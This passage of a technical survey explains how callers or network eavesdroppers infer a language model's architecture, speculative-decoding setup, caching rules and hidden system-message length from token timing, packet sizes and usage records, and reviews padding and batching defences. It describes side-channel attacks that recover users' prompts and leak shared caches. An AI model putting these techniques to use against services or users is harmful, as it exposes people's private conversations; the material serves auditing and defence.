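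Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. A model with 64 layers, a hidden size of 2,880 and otherwise the same proportions would have about 1% fewer weights in its layers, so the two would run at almost the same speed on a short prompt. But the second model's cache would be 41% larger for every token of context. It would slow down more as the prompt grew, so a caller who timed both at several prompt lengths could tell them apart.

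Comparing several prompt lengths also removes some of the uncertainty about hardware. In the idealised formula, the time per token for Llama 3 8B at 16 bits doubles at about 120,000 tokens of context on any chip, because bandwidth affects the weights and the cache equally. The model and its precision remain uncertain, because the time would double at about 60,000 tokens if a provider stored the weights at 8 bits but kept the cache at 16, and a model with a different r could produce the same result.

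In *Leaky Language Models*, Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026) carried out an attack that infers a model's architecture from token timing. They built a detailed timing model of how long NVIDIA chips take to generate a token, depending on the hardware and the language model's configuration. They then used it to search for the numbers of layers, hidden sizes and numbers of attention heads that best explained the measured times. In experiments with Llama models, the top ten guesses included a nearly correct configuration more than 90% of the time. The paper also describes a separate attack that detects speculative decoding.

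An attempt counts toward the 90% figure if at least one entry on a shortlist of ten is nearly correct. To learn a model's exact structure, a caller would still need other evidence to choose from the list. The timing model is also specific to NVIDIA, so attacking a service that runs on other chips, such as those Google designs, would require a new one. Still, the attack uses only token arrival times, which every caller of a streaming service can record.

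Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimate structure from the time to first token instead. Their method, NightVision, sends long prompts and asks for very short answers, so that processing the prompt takes up most of the wait. They model this time as

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the hidden size. The constants β and α stand for the speed of the chips and software and for fixed delays. Ellis and colleagues find them by timing open models whose structure is public. If they know d for the unknown model, they can then solve the equation for L and estimate the total number of parameters.

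Ellis and colleagues obtain d from probabilities rather than timing. Some services report the probability of each token the model chooses. Before choosing, the model multiplies its d internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the lists of scores from any number of prompts can vary in at most d independent directions. The researchers sample the same prompts many times, put the reported probabilities in a table and estimate how many independent directions it contains.

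This step takes more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost over $200,000 at one dollar per million tokens. The timing step takes 10 million tokens, or about $10 at the same price.

On 32 open models, the estimate of the hidden size was off by 23% on average. Given the correct hidden size, estimates of the numbers of layers and parameters were off by about 53% on average for models with at least three billion parameters. Some were much closer, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, which were off by about 16% for layers and 14% for parameters. For models below three billion parameters, the estimates were often off by more than 100%, probably because processing the prompt no longer took up most of the time.

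An error of 53% is large for identifying a model. An estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model could fall anywhere between about 4 and 12 billion, a range that includes most of the small models in Alhazbi's study. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models also did not fit the same β as the others. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying a model's family before timing it, but a caller who could do that would already have much of the answer. Ellis and colleagues also acknowledge that they calibrated the timing to one serving set-up and did not test it across varied ones.

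Even a perfect estimate of structure would not always identify the model. A company that continues training an existing model normally keeps its number of layers and hidden size, so the new model runs at much the same speed as the original on the same servers. Developers of closed models generally don't publish these numbers, so a caller who learned that an anonymous endpoint had 80 layers would have no official list to check it against. The caller would have to measure the suspected models in the same way and hope that they ran on similar chips.

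## Speculative decoding

The lower bound on the time per token holds only if the chip reads the model's weights once for each token. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per read, so a service may stream text faster than its main model could generate it one token at a time. The tokens also arrive in clumps, whose size an observer can measure.

### One cycle

In each cycle, a small draft model or another method that needs little compute proposes the next few tokens based on the text so far. The main model then processes all the proposals in a single pass and computes its own prediction for each position. This takes little longer than generating one token.

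The service then goes through the proposals from left to right. It keeps those before the first one that the main model rejects, replaces that one with the main model's own choice, and discards the rest. In an example from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used open-source serving program, the draft is "sunny and warm outside". The main model accepts "sunny" and "and" but chooses "clear" instead of "warm", so the service keeps "sunny and clear", drops "outside", and starts the next cycle from there.

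That pass produced three tokens. If the main model had accepted all four proposals, the pass would have produced five, because the main model also chooses the token after the last proposal. A cycle with k drafted tokens therefore yields between one and k + 1 tokens.

At temperature zero, the main model accepts a proposal only if it would have chosen the same token. At higher temperatures, the usual rule, as Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, set it out, is to accept a proposed token v with probability

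min(1, p(v) ÷ q(v))

where p is the main model's probability for the token and q is the draft model's. After a rejection, the service draws the replacement from the tokens that the main model considers more likely than the draft model does. The finished text then has exactly the probabilities it would have had without the draft model. The wording of an answer therefore does not show whether a service speculates, and an observer has to look at how the answer arrives.

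The average acceptance rate at a given position is the overlap between the two models' predictions, calculated by taking the smaller of p and q for each token and adding up the results. Suppose the main model gives "sunny" 0.6, "cloudy" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8.

### How many tokens a cycle yields

A proposal counts only if the main model has accepted every proposal before it. If the acceptance rate is a at every position, the first proposal adds a tokens on average, the second a², and so on. With the one token that the main model always supplies, the expected number of tokens per cycle is

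1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens and a = 0.8, this gives (1 − 0.328) ÷ 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. With a = 0.5, it gives about 1.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the same formula but wrongly gives 3.4 for five drafted tokens, when the correct result is 3.7.

The same assumption gives the share of cycles that yield each number of tokens:

| Tokens in the cycle | a = 0.8 | a = 0.5 |
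|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 13% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 41% | 6.25% |

With a good draft model, the most common result is a full clump of five tokens, and with a poor one it is a single token.

Speculative decoding can make a model look much smaller than it is to anyone who estimates its size from average speed. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits needs at least 20.9 ms per pass on one H100. At 3.4 tokens per pass, the average falls to about 6.2 ms per token, ignoring the time spent on drafting. An observer who assumed one token per pass would estimate about 21 billion parameters. A caller can avoid this mistake by measuring the time between clumps of tokens, which still reflects a whole pass, provided the service sends each clump as soon as it is ready.

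### What determines the size of a clump

Clump sizes depend partly on the text. A small model can easily predict the next number when the answer counts from 1 to 100, but it will often be wrong when the answer needs an unusual word. Clump sizes also depend on how well the source of the predictions matches the main model, and operators can choose from many sources.

The developers of vLLM tested several drafters on Google's Gemma 4 26B, using AMD chips. EAGLE-3 is a small network that reads the main model's internal state at three depths and guesses one token after another. Google's drafter for Gemma 4 uses multi-token prediction (MTP) and shares the main model's cache. DFlash guesses a whole block of tokens at once. The table shows the average number of tokens per cycle on two kinds of task.

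| Source of guesses | Drafted tokens | School maths problems | Short Python tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EAGLE-3 | 4 | 3.27 | 3.00 |
| Gemma 4 MTP | 4 | 4.35 | 3.93 |
| DFlash | 7 | 5.05 | 4.22 |

The main model is the same in every row. With four drafted tokens, replacing EAGLE-3 with Google's drafter added about one token per cycle, while switching from Python to maths added 0.3 to 0.4 tokens.

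The formula fits these results well. With EAGLE-3 on the maths problems, the main model accepted the first proposed token in 80% of cycles. A constant acceptance rate of 0.8 would give 3.36 tokens per cycle. The measured figure was slightly lower, at 3.27, because the main model accepted later proposed tokens a little less often.

Some methods copy likely continuations from a stored collection of text, or from sequences the model has already produced, instead of using a draft network. The main model then checks these continuations.

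With speculative decoding, an observer sees bursts of packets at regular intervals with short silences between them, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Some servers instead put all the tokens from a cycle into one packet, whose size gives a rough count of the tokens.

A service that sends several tokens in one packet may be using speculative decoding, or it may be grouping tokens before sending them. Speculative decoding is the better explanation if packets contain more tokens when the text is easier to predict.

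### Two studies that recognised prompts

Researchers first used these patterns to try to work out what a user had asked. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers and, separately, for 50 random numbers. A classifier using only packet timing distinguished the two requests with 94.7% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

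In *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024, later revised), Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues used 50 medical questions and open models they ran themselves. They measured the number of tokens in each cycle, or the packet sizes that reflect it. Guessing would have identified the right question 2% of the time.

| Method | Source of guesses | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
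|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Stored conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Sequences the model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | A small network attached to the main model | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The differences between the rows do not show which method leaks most, because each method ran with a different main model.

Both teams trained and tested each classifier on a service they already knew, with only the prompt unknown, so none of these figures measures how well speculation identifies a model. The results do show that the pattern is repeatable, since two runs of the same question produced similar sequences of clumps and different questions produced clearly different ones.

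This repeatability could also help a caller recognise a serving stack, since a different pattern for the same prompt would suggest that something in the service had changed. Neither study tested this. The caller would have to keep the wording identical, because accuracy fell to between 19% and 40% when Wei and colleagues trained on one version of the questions and tested on a rephrased one. This would be harder for a network observer, because an unfamiliar pattern could come from an unfamiliar question as easily as from a different model.

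Clump sizes were also a more dependable signal than timing. Wei and colleagues tested both using Llama 3 8B with EAGLE on a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. Packet sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the intervals between packets. When they simulated a heavily loaded server, accuracy fell to 6.4% for intervals and did not change for sizes. Carlini and Nasr had far more success with timing, but they had only two requests to distinguish.

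### Detecting how a service speculates

A caller can test for speculative decoding by comparing how fast a model writes easy and difficult text. Carlini and Nasr measured how long three releases of GPT-4 took to write their first 100 tokens on easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and on harder ones, such as writing a program that checks for prime numbers. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A preview release of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on them.

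OpenAI had evidently introduced a method whose speed depends on the text. It may have been speculative decoding, but other methods, such as letting a model skip some layers for easy tokens, could produce the same difference. Carlini and Nasr did not try to determine which one OpenAI used.

Wei and colleagues recovered two settings of LADE, which stores short sequences of N tokens and uses them as guesses, by counting the tokens in each cycle. When they asked the model to repeat the letter A 60 times, nearly every guess was right, so the largest clump reached its limit of N − 1 tokens. This was 3, 4 and 5 tokens when N was 4, 5 and 6, respectively.

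The other setting, G, is the number of continuations that LADE stores for each token. The researchers asked for a repeated series of sentences that all began with "I run". With G set to 3, the guesses succeeded when the series had up to three sentences. With four, the guess after "run" failed every time because LADE had already discarded the correct continuation. The same reasoning should work for a draft model with a fixed draft length. If the clumps never exceed five tokens, even on very predictable text, the service is probably drafting four tokens at a time.

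The most specific finding about a commercial service comes from Majidi and colleagues, who reported in July 2026 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash uses speculative decoding and that its draft model has a context of about 128,000 tokens. They inferred both from token arrival times. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so its draft model would process only a fraction of the longest ones.

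A limit of this kind would plausibly change the speed once the prompt exceeded it, because the draft model would guess less accurately or the service would stop using it. But long prompts slow speculation for other reasons too. *OWL* (2025) reports that EAGLE-3 slowed generation to 0.81 times its normal speed on long inputs. *Windowed-MTP* (Valliappan, 2026) reports that a built-in MTP drafter typically rereads the whole cache for each token it drafts, so the work per token rises steadily with the length of the conversation.

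The main model also slows down as the conversation grows, so a caller looking for a draft limit has to distinguish a sudden slowdown from this gradual one.

There is less evidence that packets reveal speculative decoding than some citations suggest. Zhang and colleagues credit "Nazar et al." with detecting speculative decoding and similar accelerators from packet sizes and timing alone. Their reference is to a 2024 paper in which Najmeh Nazari and colleagues sort models running on small devices into architectural families by their patterns of memory use, so it does not support a claim about packets. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) did study how speculative decoding changes packet timing and size, but their aim was to learn about users' prompts and the responses to them.

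### From a pattern of speculation to a model

Majidi and colleagues knew they were timing Gemini 2.5 Flash and learned from the timings how Google serves it. Identifying an anonymous model from its pattern of speculative decoding is much less reliable, because an operator can change the pattern without changing the model.

In vLLM, the operator chooses the drafting method, the draft model and the number of drafted tokens when starting the server. Red Hat, DeepSeek and a group called Z-Lab all publish draft models for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so two honest providers of that model could easily produce different clumps.

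Speculative decoding patterns would be more characteristic of a model if every model came with its own drafter, as some now do. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models include one, and Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek uses multi-token prediction in production. But operators still have reasons to replace a built-in drafter. In vLLM's tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran 1.28 to 1.49 times as fast with its built-in drafter as without speculation, and 1.77 to 2.06 times as fast with DFlash. For Qwen3.6-27B, the built-in drafter was faster than DFlash. A provider that tuned each model for speed would therefore use DFlash for the first model and the built-in drafter for the second.

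Unrelated models can also look alike. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M3 come from different companies, but EAGLE-3 generally worked best for both when it drafted four tokens at a time. If their providers used that setting, neither model would produce a clump of more than five tokens.

Lookup methods reveal even less about the main model. If a service takes its guesses from a fixed store of text, the guesses depend only on the store, the settings and the words written so far. Two models that share a tokenizer and write the same sentence at temperature zero would then produce the same clumps of tokens.

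Providers can also change their methods at any time. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on the timing of four commercial models and tested them repeatedly over a month. Accuracy stayed high for both Claude models and declined slowly for GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 it stayed high and then suddenly fell to chance, which they took as a sign that OpenAI had changed how it served the model, though nothing else indicated a change. A buyer relying on timing could have concluded that OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5, when it might only have changed the draft model.

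A buyer who already knows the model can learn more about the serving stack. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) identified the serving program, the type of chip and the software that computes attention from the text of the answers. Different hardware and software round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a word. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, Qwen2.5-7B gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on one stack and 56% on another.

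The researchers tested three small models on 30 combinations of hardware and software. At temperature zero, their classifiers identified every component correctly. At higher temperatures, they named the right serving program 76% to 80% of the time on average, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. But the researchers assume the tester knows the model and its system prompt and can run reference copies, and running copies is impossible for models whose weights are secret.

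Speculative decoding would be stronger evidence that two endpoints run the same model if their outputs matched in detail. Suppose a caller sends both the same long prompts at temperature zero and gets back the same text with the same breaks between clumps. The identical text already suggests the same main model. If the guesses come from a draft network, the identical breaks suggest that the endpoints also share that network and its settings, because a different network would be unlikely to guess wrong at all the same words. Developers train draft networks such as EAGLE-3 and DFlash for one particular main model, so a shared network would be further evidence of a match. No published experiment appears to have measured how often two unrelated endpoints would pass this test, and two endpoints that failed it might still be running identical weights.

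## Prompt caching

Prompt caching shortens the wait before the first token, whereas speculative decoding changes how fast the rest of the answer arrives. Many services also report caching in the usage record, so a caller can often detect it without timing anything.

### Why a repeated opening is faster

Processing a prompt fills the key-value cache, the model's record of earlier tokens. If two requests begin with the same text, the server can keep the results for the shared part and compute only the rest of the second request. Anthropic's 2024 launch announcement, *Prompt caching with Claude*, reported that caching cut the wait from 11.5 seconds to 2.4 on a 100,000-token prompt and from 1.6 seconds to 1.1 on a 10,000-token prompt.

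These figures imply that caching saves roughly 50 to 90 microseconds per token. At that rate, caching a 1,000-token opening would save less than a tenth of a second, which queueing and network delays can easily hide.

Reuse works only if the results for the shared part do not depend on what follows it. Nearly all chat models are decoder-only, which means that each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. The state of the token at position i after layer l is

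h(i, l) = f(h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1), …, h(i, l−1))

and no later position appears on the right-hand side. Two prompts with the same first n tokens therefore have the same states for those tokens after the first layer, hence after the second, and so on to the top. In a bidirectional encoder, such as Google's BERT, f takes in every position in the text. Such a model would give "bank" different states in "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank of the river flooded", so its server could not reuse the work on "The bank". It could only store results for complete texts.

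The stored results are also useless to any other model. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding tool that each model has its own cache, so switching models means processing the entire request again. So if a caller sends a long random text under one model name, then sends it again under another, and the provider reports it as cached, the two names almost certainly use the same weights. A cache miss would prove little, because a provider may keep separate caches for two names of one model.

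### The audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested which services cache prompts and whether they share the cache between customers. They compared response times for new prompts with response times for prompts whose opening the service had recently processed. If a service caches nothing, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between them:

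D = max over t of |F_repeated(t) − F_new(t)|

where F(t) is the share of responses that began within t seconds. Gu and colleagues counted a result as caching only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 times in each set, the number that Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, used in a follow-up study, D has to be about 0.28. A service would pass that mark if it answered 70% of the repeated prompts within 0.4 seconds but only 40% of the new ones.

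The audit detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all their customers. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that shared caches exposed other users' prompts.

Gu and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how easily its caching could be detected, even though larger models do more work per token. They also timed OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers for use in search. Many embedding models are bidirectional encoders, but OpenAI had not disclosed the design of this one. It responded faster to a text that shared only its opening with an earlier text, which neither a bidirectional encoder nor a store of complete texts could explain. They concluded that it is a decoder-only Transformer.

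The timing shows only that earlier positions do not depend on later ones. This is also true of a recurrent network, though a Transformer is much more likely. The same test would reveal almost nothing about a chat model, because nearly all chat models would pass it.

### Documented rules that differ

A caller can learn more from the rules that services publish to help customers plan their costs. One rule sets the shortest opening that the service will cache. The current values in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and in the documentation from OpenAI and Google include these:

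| Shortest opening | Models |
|---|---|
| 512 tokens | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| 1,024 tokens | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5; GPT-5.6 and later |
| 2,048 tokens | Claude Opus 4.7; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| 4,096 tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash |

A caller can find an endpoint's minimum by sending texts of increasing length, each twice, and noting the shortest one marked as cached in the second reply. An anonymous endpoint that cached a 600-token text would not match the caching rules of any model in the lower three rows. Even the successive versions Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 have different minimums.

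Services also round the count differently. If a server stores results in blocks of B tokens, an opening of n shared tokens produces a reported count of

B × ⌊n ÷ B⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With blocks of 128, an opening of 1,500 tokens would show up as 1,408. OpenAI rounds down to a multiple of 128 for models before GPT-5.6 and reports the exact figure for later ones. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, sent prompts to OpenAI and Anthropic through the same five gateways. Every reused OpenAI prompt came back as 1,408 cached tokens, while the Anthropic counts ranged from 1,066 to 1,074.

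However, Parikh saw 1,152 cached tokens with Grok 4.7, which is nine times 128, so cached token counts in multiples of 128 are not unique to OpenAI.

For some OpenAI models, the rounding also reveals the approximate length of a hidden system message that OpenAI puts before every prompt. That message would explain how GPT-5.5 knew the date when Parikh was billed for only 11 tokens. Cached openings for GPT-5.5 can end only at every 2,048th token, counted from the start of the hidden message, but the reported count excludes the hidden tokens. If the hidden message is 300 tokens long and a caller repeats a 3,000-token prompt, the cached opening ends at token 2,048. It includes 1,748 visible tokens, which OpenAI would round down to 1,664. From that figure, the caller could infer that the hidden message is between 257 and 384 tokens long.

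Where a service allows a cached opening to end makes a further difference. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* gives the example of a customer who sends a financial report three times in a row, each time with a different question after it in the same message. If each service follows its documentation, the customer should see this:

| Service | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Reuses most of the report | Reuses most of the report |
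| DeepSeek | No reuse | Reuses the report |
| GPT-5.6 and later, automatic mode | No reuse | No reuse |
| Claude, automatic mode | No reuse | No reuse |

Older OpenAI models save end points at regular intervals, so some fall inside the report. Newer OpenAI models and Claude save one at the end of the message, after the question that changes. DeepSeek saves the shared part separately once it has detected two requests with the same opening. It also saves end points at fixed intervals in long texts, so a very long report might produce a partial match on the second question.

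Providers also keep cached openings for different lengths of time. Claude's default is five minutes, renewed with each use, and customers can pay for an hour. GPT-5.6 and later keep an entry for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. DeepSeek usually clears unused entries after a few hours to a few days. A match after three hours would therefore make Claude unlikely. A miss after only three minutes is possible with any provider. OpenAI, for instance, stores entries on individual machines and may send a request to a different one when traffic is heavy.

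### Why the rules identify a provider more readily than a model

Most of these rules come from a provider's serving software and price list, which apply to many models at once. DigitalOcean's *Release Note* (2026) announces automatic caching for 14 open models from seven developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and OpenAI. A caller who recognised DigitalOcean's way of caching could identify the host but not which of the 14 models was answering. Caching is even less useful to a buyer who suspects a substitution, because a host that sold Gemma under Llama's name would probably cache both in the same way.

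Caching rules for the same model can also differ between hosts. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, has its own minimum lengths and its own names for the fields in the usage record. In *Implicit Context Caching does not work with Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Google employee gave the model's minimum as 4,096 tokens. Users replied that it had been 2,048 at launch and still was on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

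As that complaint suggests, providers change the rules without changing the model. An earlier version of Google's *Context caching* listed different minimums for the Gemini 2.5 models from those in the table above. When OpenAI introduced caching in 2024, it charged half price for reused tokens. It now charges a tenth on most models since GPT-5.6, and a twentieth on GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra. Mistral's *Prompt caching* also lists a tenth, so that ratio does little to narrow down the model. Claude Fable 5.2's ratio of one fortieth is more distinctive, but a reseller can set its own prices.

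Recognising the provider is still useful when a company serves its own closed models, because it also reveals the developer. A model-specific rule, such as the minimum prompt length for caching on each Claude version, can then narrow down the model.

A few cache rules follow from a model's design. DeepSeek attributes its rule of matching only complete saved units to sliding-window attention, in which a token draws on a limited number of recent tokens. A server that keeps only those recent tokens probably can't cut a stored prompt back to an arbitrary earlier point, so it has to save the useful points separately. In its original announcement, DeepSeek (2024) also credited the attention design of its V2 model with making disk caching practical. Such a rule suggests a type of architecture, but other developers can adopt the same type.

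### What has changed since the audit

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported their findings. OpenAI now states in its documentation that organisations do not share caches. Anthropic, on its own service, also separates the caches of workspaces within an organisation. DeepInfra, one of the seven providers that had shared caches, now documents its caching and reports the number of cached tokens with each reply.

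Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. Requests through OpenRouter did share caches, because OpenRouter sent its customers' requests through its own account with each provider. Customers who supplied their own provider keys had separate caches. Sun and colleagues found that none of the five gateways they examined gave each customer a separate provider account by default. A caller using a gateway may therefore see cached tokens for a common prompt opening they have never sent, and needs fresh random text to measure a service's caching rules.

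Cached-token counts have also made timing less important. Fahey tested nine setups in which the same account sent both the original and the repeated prompts. The usage record showed reuse in seven, and the timing test detected a difference in four. In one of those four, with Groq, the repeated prompts took longer on average than the new ones (0.77 seconds against 0.46), so the difference was not the expected speedup.

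Open reporting can also mislead a caller who compares input counts, as Chen's method does. Anthropic splits the input count into three fields: tokens read from the cache, tokens written to it, and the rest. In Anthropic's example, a request with 100,000 cached tokens and a 50-token message shows an input count of 50. Unless the caller adds the three fields together, a repeated prompt could seem to have gone through a different tokenizer.

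## What is left after batching and padding

A provider can change the size and timing of its packets without altering the model. Some providers do this to protect users from eavesdroppers, and others do it to save computing time or to update the customer's screen less often.

The practices that matter are request batching, token grouping, padding, packet injection (adding whole packets that carry no text), and sending the finished answer in one piece. The first four columns of the table concern a network observer, and the last concerns an API caller.

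| Practice | Packet size | Burst pattern | Inter-token time | Total time | Reported token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request batching | Unchanged | Durations change, sizes do not | Blurred by load | Blurred by load | Unchanged |
| Token grouping | Shows only the length of a group | Blurred | Average survives | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Padding to a fixed size | Removed | Sizes go, packet numbers and durations stay | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
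| Random padding | Blurred | Blurred | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Packet injection | Blurred | Blurred | Blurred | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Whole answer at once | Shows only the total length | One burst | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last column never changes because none of the five practices adds or removes a token. The service writes the token count into the message, and the customer reads it after decryption.

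### Request batching

Sharing a chip among many conversations changes the pace of each stream but not the text in each packet. In continuous batching, new requests join the batch and finished ones leave it between steps, so the pace can change in the middle of an answer.

The effect is large on a busy commercial service. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) timed OpenAI's GPT-4o on five days. With extreme values excluded, network delay varied by about 30%, while the time per token varied more than twofold. Most of the noise therefore came from OpenAI's servers. To compensate, the researchers sent their own requests every minute and used the median of five recent measurements as the current speed.

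That correction helps somebody who already knows the model, as they did. It is less useful for identifying an unknown model, because a small model on a busy server can run at the same speed as a large model on a quiet server. Timing a known endpoint at the same hour for comparison helps only if both endpoints are equally busy.

Packet sizes should hold up better, since load does not change the text. Wei and colleagues reported that accuracy based on sizes was unchanged under heavy load, but this is weak evidence because they simulated load by lengthening the time between steps, without changing the sizes. On a real server, an operator might reduce speculative decoding at busy times, which would shrink the groups of tokens sent together.

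No published study appears to have tested model identification under deliberately heavy request batching. The closest is a test by Alhazbi and colleagues on recordings from a different day, which covers only the load changes that happened to occur between the two days.

### Token grouping

If a server collects N tokens before it sends them, the observer sees

packet size = h + n1 + n2 + … + nN

interval = t1 + t2 + … + tN

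where h is the fixed frame, n1, n2 and so on are the lengths of the tokens, and t1, t2 and so on are the times the model took to produce them. The individual lengths and times disappear, as do any speculative clumps that fall inside a group. The average speed does not. Five tokens every 100 ms is still 20 ms per token, and an observer can estimate the number of tokens in a group by dividing its length by that of a typical token. McDonald and Bar Or used 4.52 characters for this.

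A server can instead send whatever it has at fixed moments, say every 100 ms. The intervals between packets then don't depend on the model's speed, but the packet sizes do. A model that needs 20 ms per token produces five tokens for each packet, and one that needs 50 ms produces two. Grouping by time hides the speed only if the server also pads the packets.

Grouping tokens delays the text. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the median interval between the server's packets ranged from about 19 to 52 ms, depending on the model. At those rates, new text would appear every 95 to 260 ms with groups of five, and every 0.4 to 1 second with groups of 20. Grouping does save bandwidth, because all the tokens in a group share one frame.

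Some services already grouped tokens before providers changed their systems in 2025. Using recordings from before the changes, McDonald and Bar Or estimated that OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI sent one token per message. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models averaged 4.4, Claude 3 Haiku 6.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 55.3. They suspect that the providers that grouped tokens did so to cut the number of messages rather than for security.

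Such batching habits can help an observer narrow down the service. A stream with 55 tokens per message was very unlikely to have come from OpenAI at the time. But these habits are evidence about a company's software, and the company can quickly change the setting.

Wei and colleagues instead suggest that services using speculative decoding split each clump into single-token packets and spread them over the time until the next clump. The server would also have to cap the number of packets per cycle and carry any surplus into the next one, or an observer could count them. The researchers did not test this and expect it to slow some answers.

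### Padding

The simplest form of padding rounds each piece of text up to a multiple of a fixed block:

padded length = B × ⌈n ÷ B⌉

where n is the length of the text, B is the block size and the brackets mean rounding up. The first six tokens of Gemma 4's answer "That's a fantastic question!" show the effect.

| Token | Length in bytes | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That" | 4 | 8 | 16 |
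| "'" | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| "s" | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| " a" | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| " fantastic" | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| " question" | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 27 | 64 | 96 |

With blocks of 8, an observer can still distinguish long tokens from short ones. Over a long answer, the share of long tokens would give a rough idea of how finely the tokenizer splits words. With blocks of 16, all six messages look the same. Padding to 16 more than triples the text, but each message in this sample also has an 88-byte frame, so the whole stream grows only 12%, from 555 to 624 bytes.

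The observer can still count six messages and infer six tokens. But without the lengths, the observer no longer knows how much text those tokens cover, so the count reveals little about the tokenizer.

Padding each token separately is not enough when a packet holds several. If speculative decoding produces the three tokens of " a fantastic question" in one cycle, padding each to 16 bytes makes 48 bytes, while a single token takes 16, so the packet size reveals the number of tokens in the cycle. When Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length, they could still identify which of 50 medical questions had been asked about 80% of the time with one speculative method and 40% to 50% of the time with another, at a temperature of 0.3. The server has to pad the whole packet to the size it would have with the most tokens it could hold.

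Many services instead add a random number of bytes, which uses less bandwidth but is easier to average out. If the padding is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 48 bytes, it averages 24 bytes with a standard deviation of about 14. An observer who knows the range can subtract 24 from the average packet size. Over a 300-token answer, the remaining error from the padding is about 14 ÷ √300, or 0.8 bytes per token.

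An error of 0.8 bytes would hide the difference between two modern tokenizers. Llama 3 and Llama 4, for example, split the 60-character fox sentence into 15 and 16 tokens, or 4.0 and 3.75 characters per token. With 100 answers of that length from one service, the error falls to about 0.08 bytes, and a difference of a quarter of a byte could be visible if the answers were on similar subjects.

Random padding doesn't hide the frame's size well either. One packet in 49 gets no padding, so in a long answer the smallest packet will usually be only a few bytes larger than the frame. If the frame contains the model's name, the length of that name is still partly exposed.

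Padding adds the most overhead when each packet carries one token, so it makes sense to combine it with grouping. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens of 4.5 bytes each, and each message has an 88-byte frame. Sending one token per message takes about 27,800 bytes. Sending groups of five, each padded to 64 bytes, takes 60 × (88 + 64) = 9,120 bytes. The protected stream would be about a third of the size of the unprotected one, but tokens would be delayed while each group fills.

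### Injected packets

Packet injection hides the real packets among fake ones without slowing the text. McDonald and Bar Or simulated this on recorded traffic by adding fake packets with sizes that imitated the real ones, at random intervals that averaged half the service's usual gap between packets. This typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Fake packets scaled this way would still reveal a model's speed to someone trying to identify it. A model that sends a packet every 20 ms produces 50 real packets and about 100 fake ones per second, while one that sends a packet every 50 ms produces 20 real and about 40 fake. The totals, about 150 and 60, are in the same proportion as the original speeds. A provider could avoid this by injecting packets at a rate that doesn't depend on the model.

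An API caller, who receives the plain text, can ignore both kinds of camouflage.

### How the defences performed against eavesdroppers

All the measurements in this part concern leaks about users' prompts and conversations. The eavesdropper already knew which service the traffic came from, so the scores do not measure how well a defence hides which model is answering.

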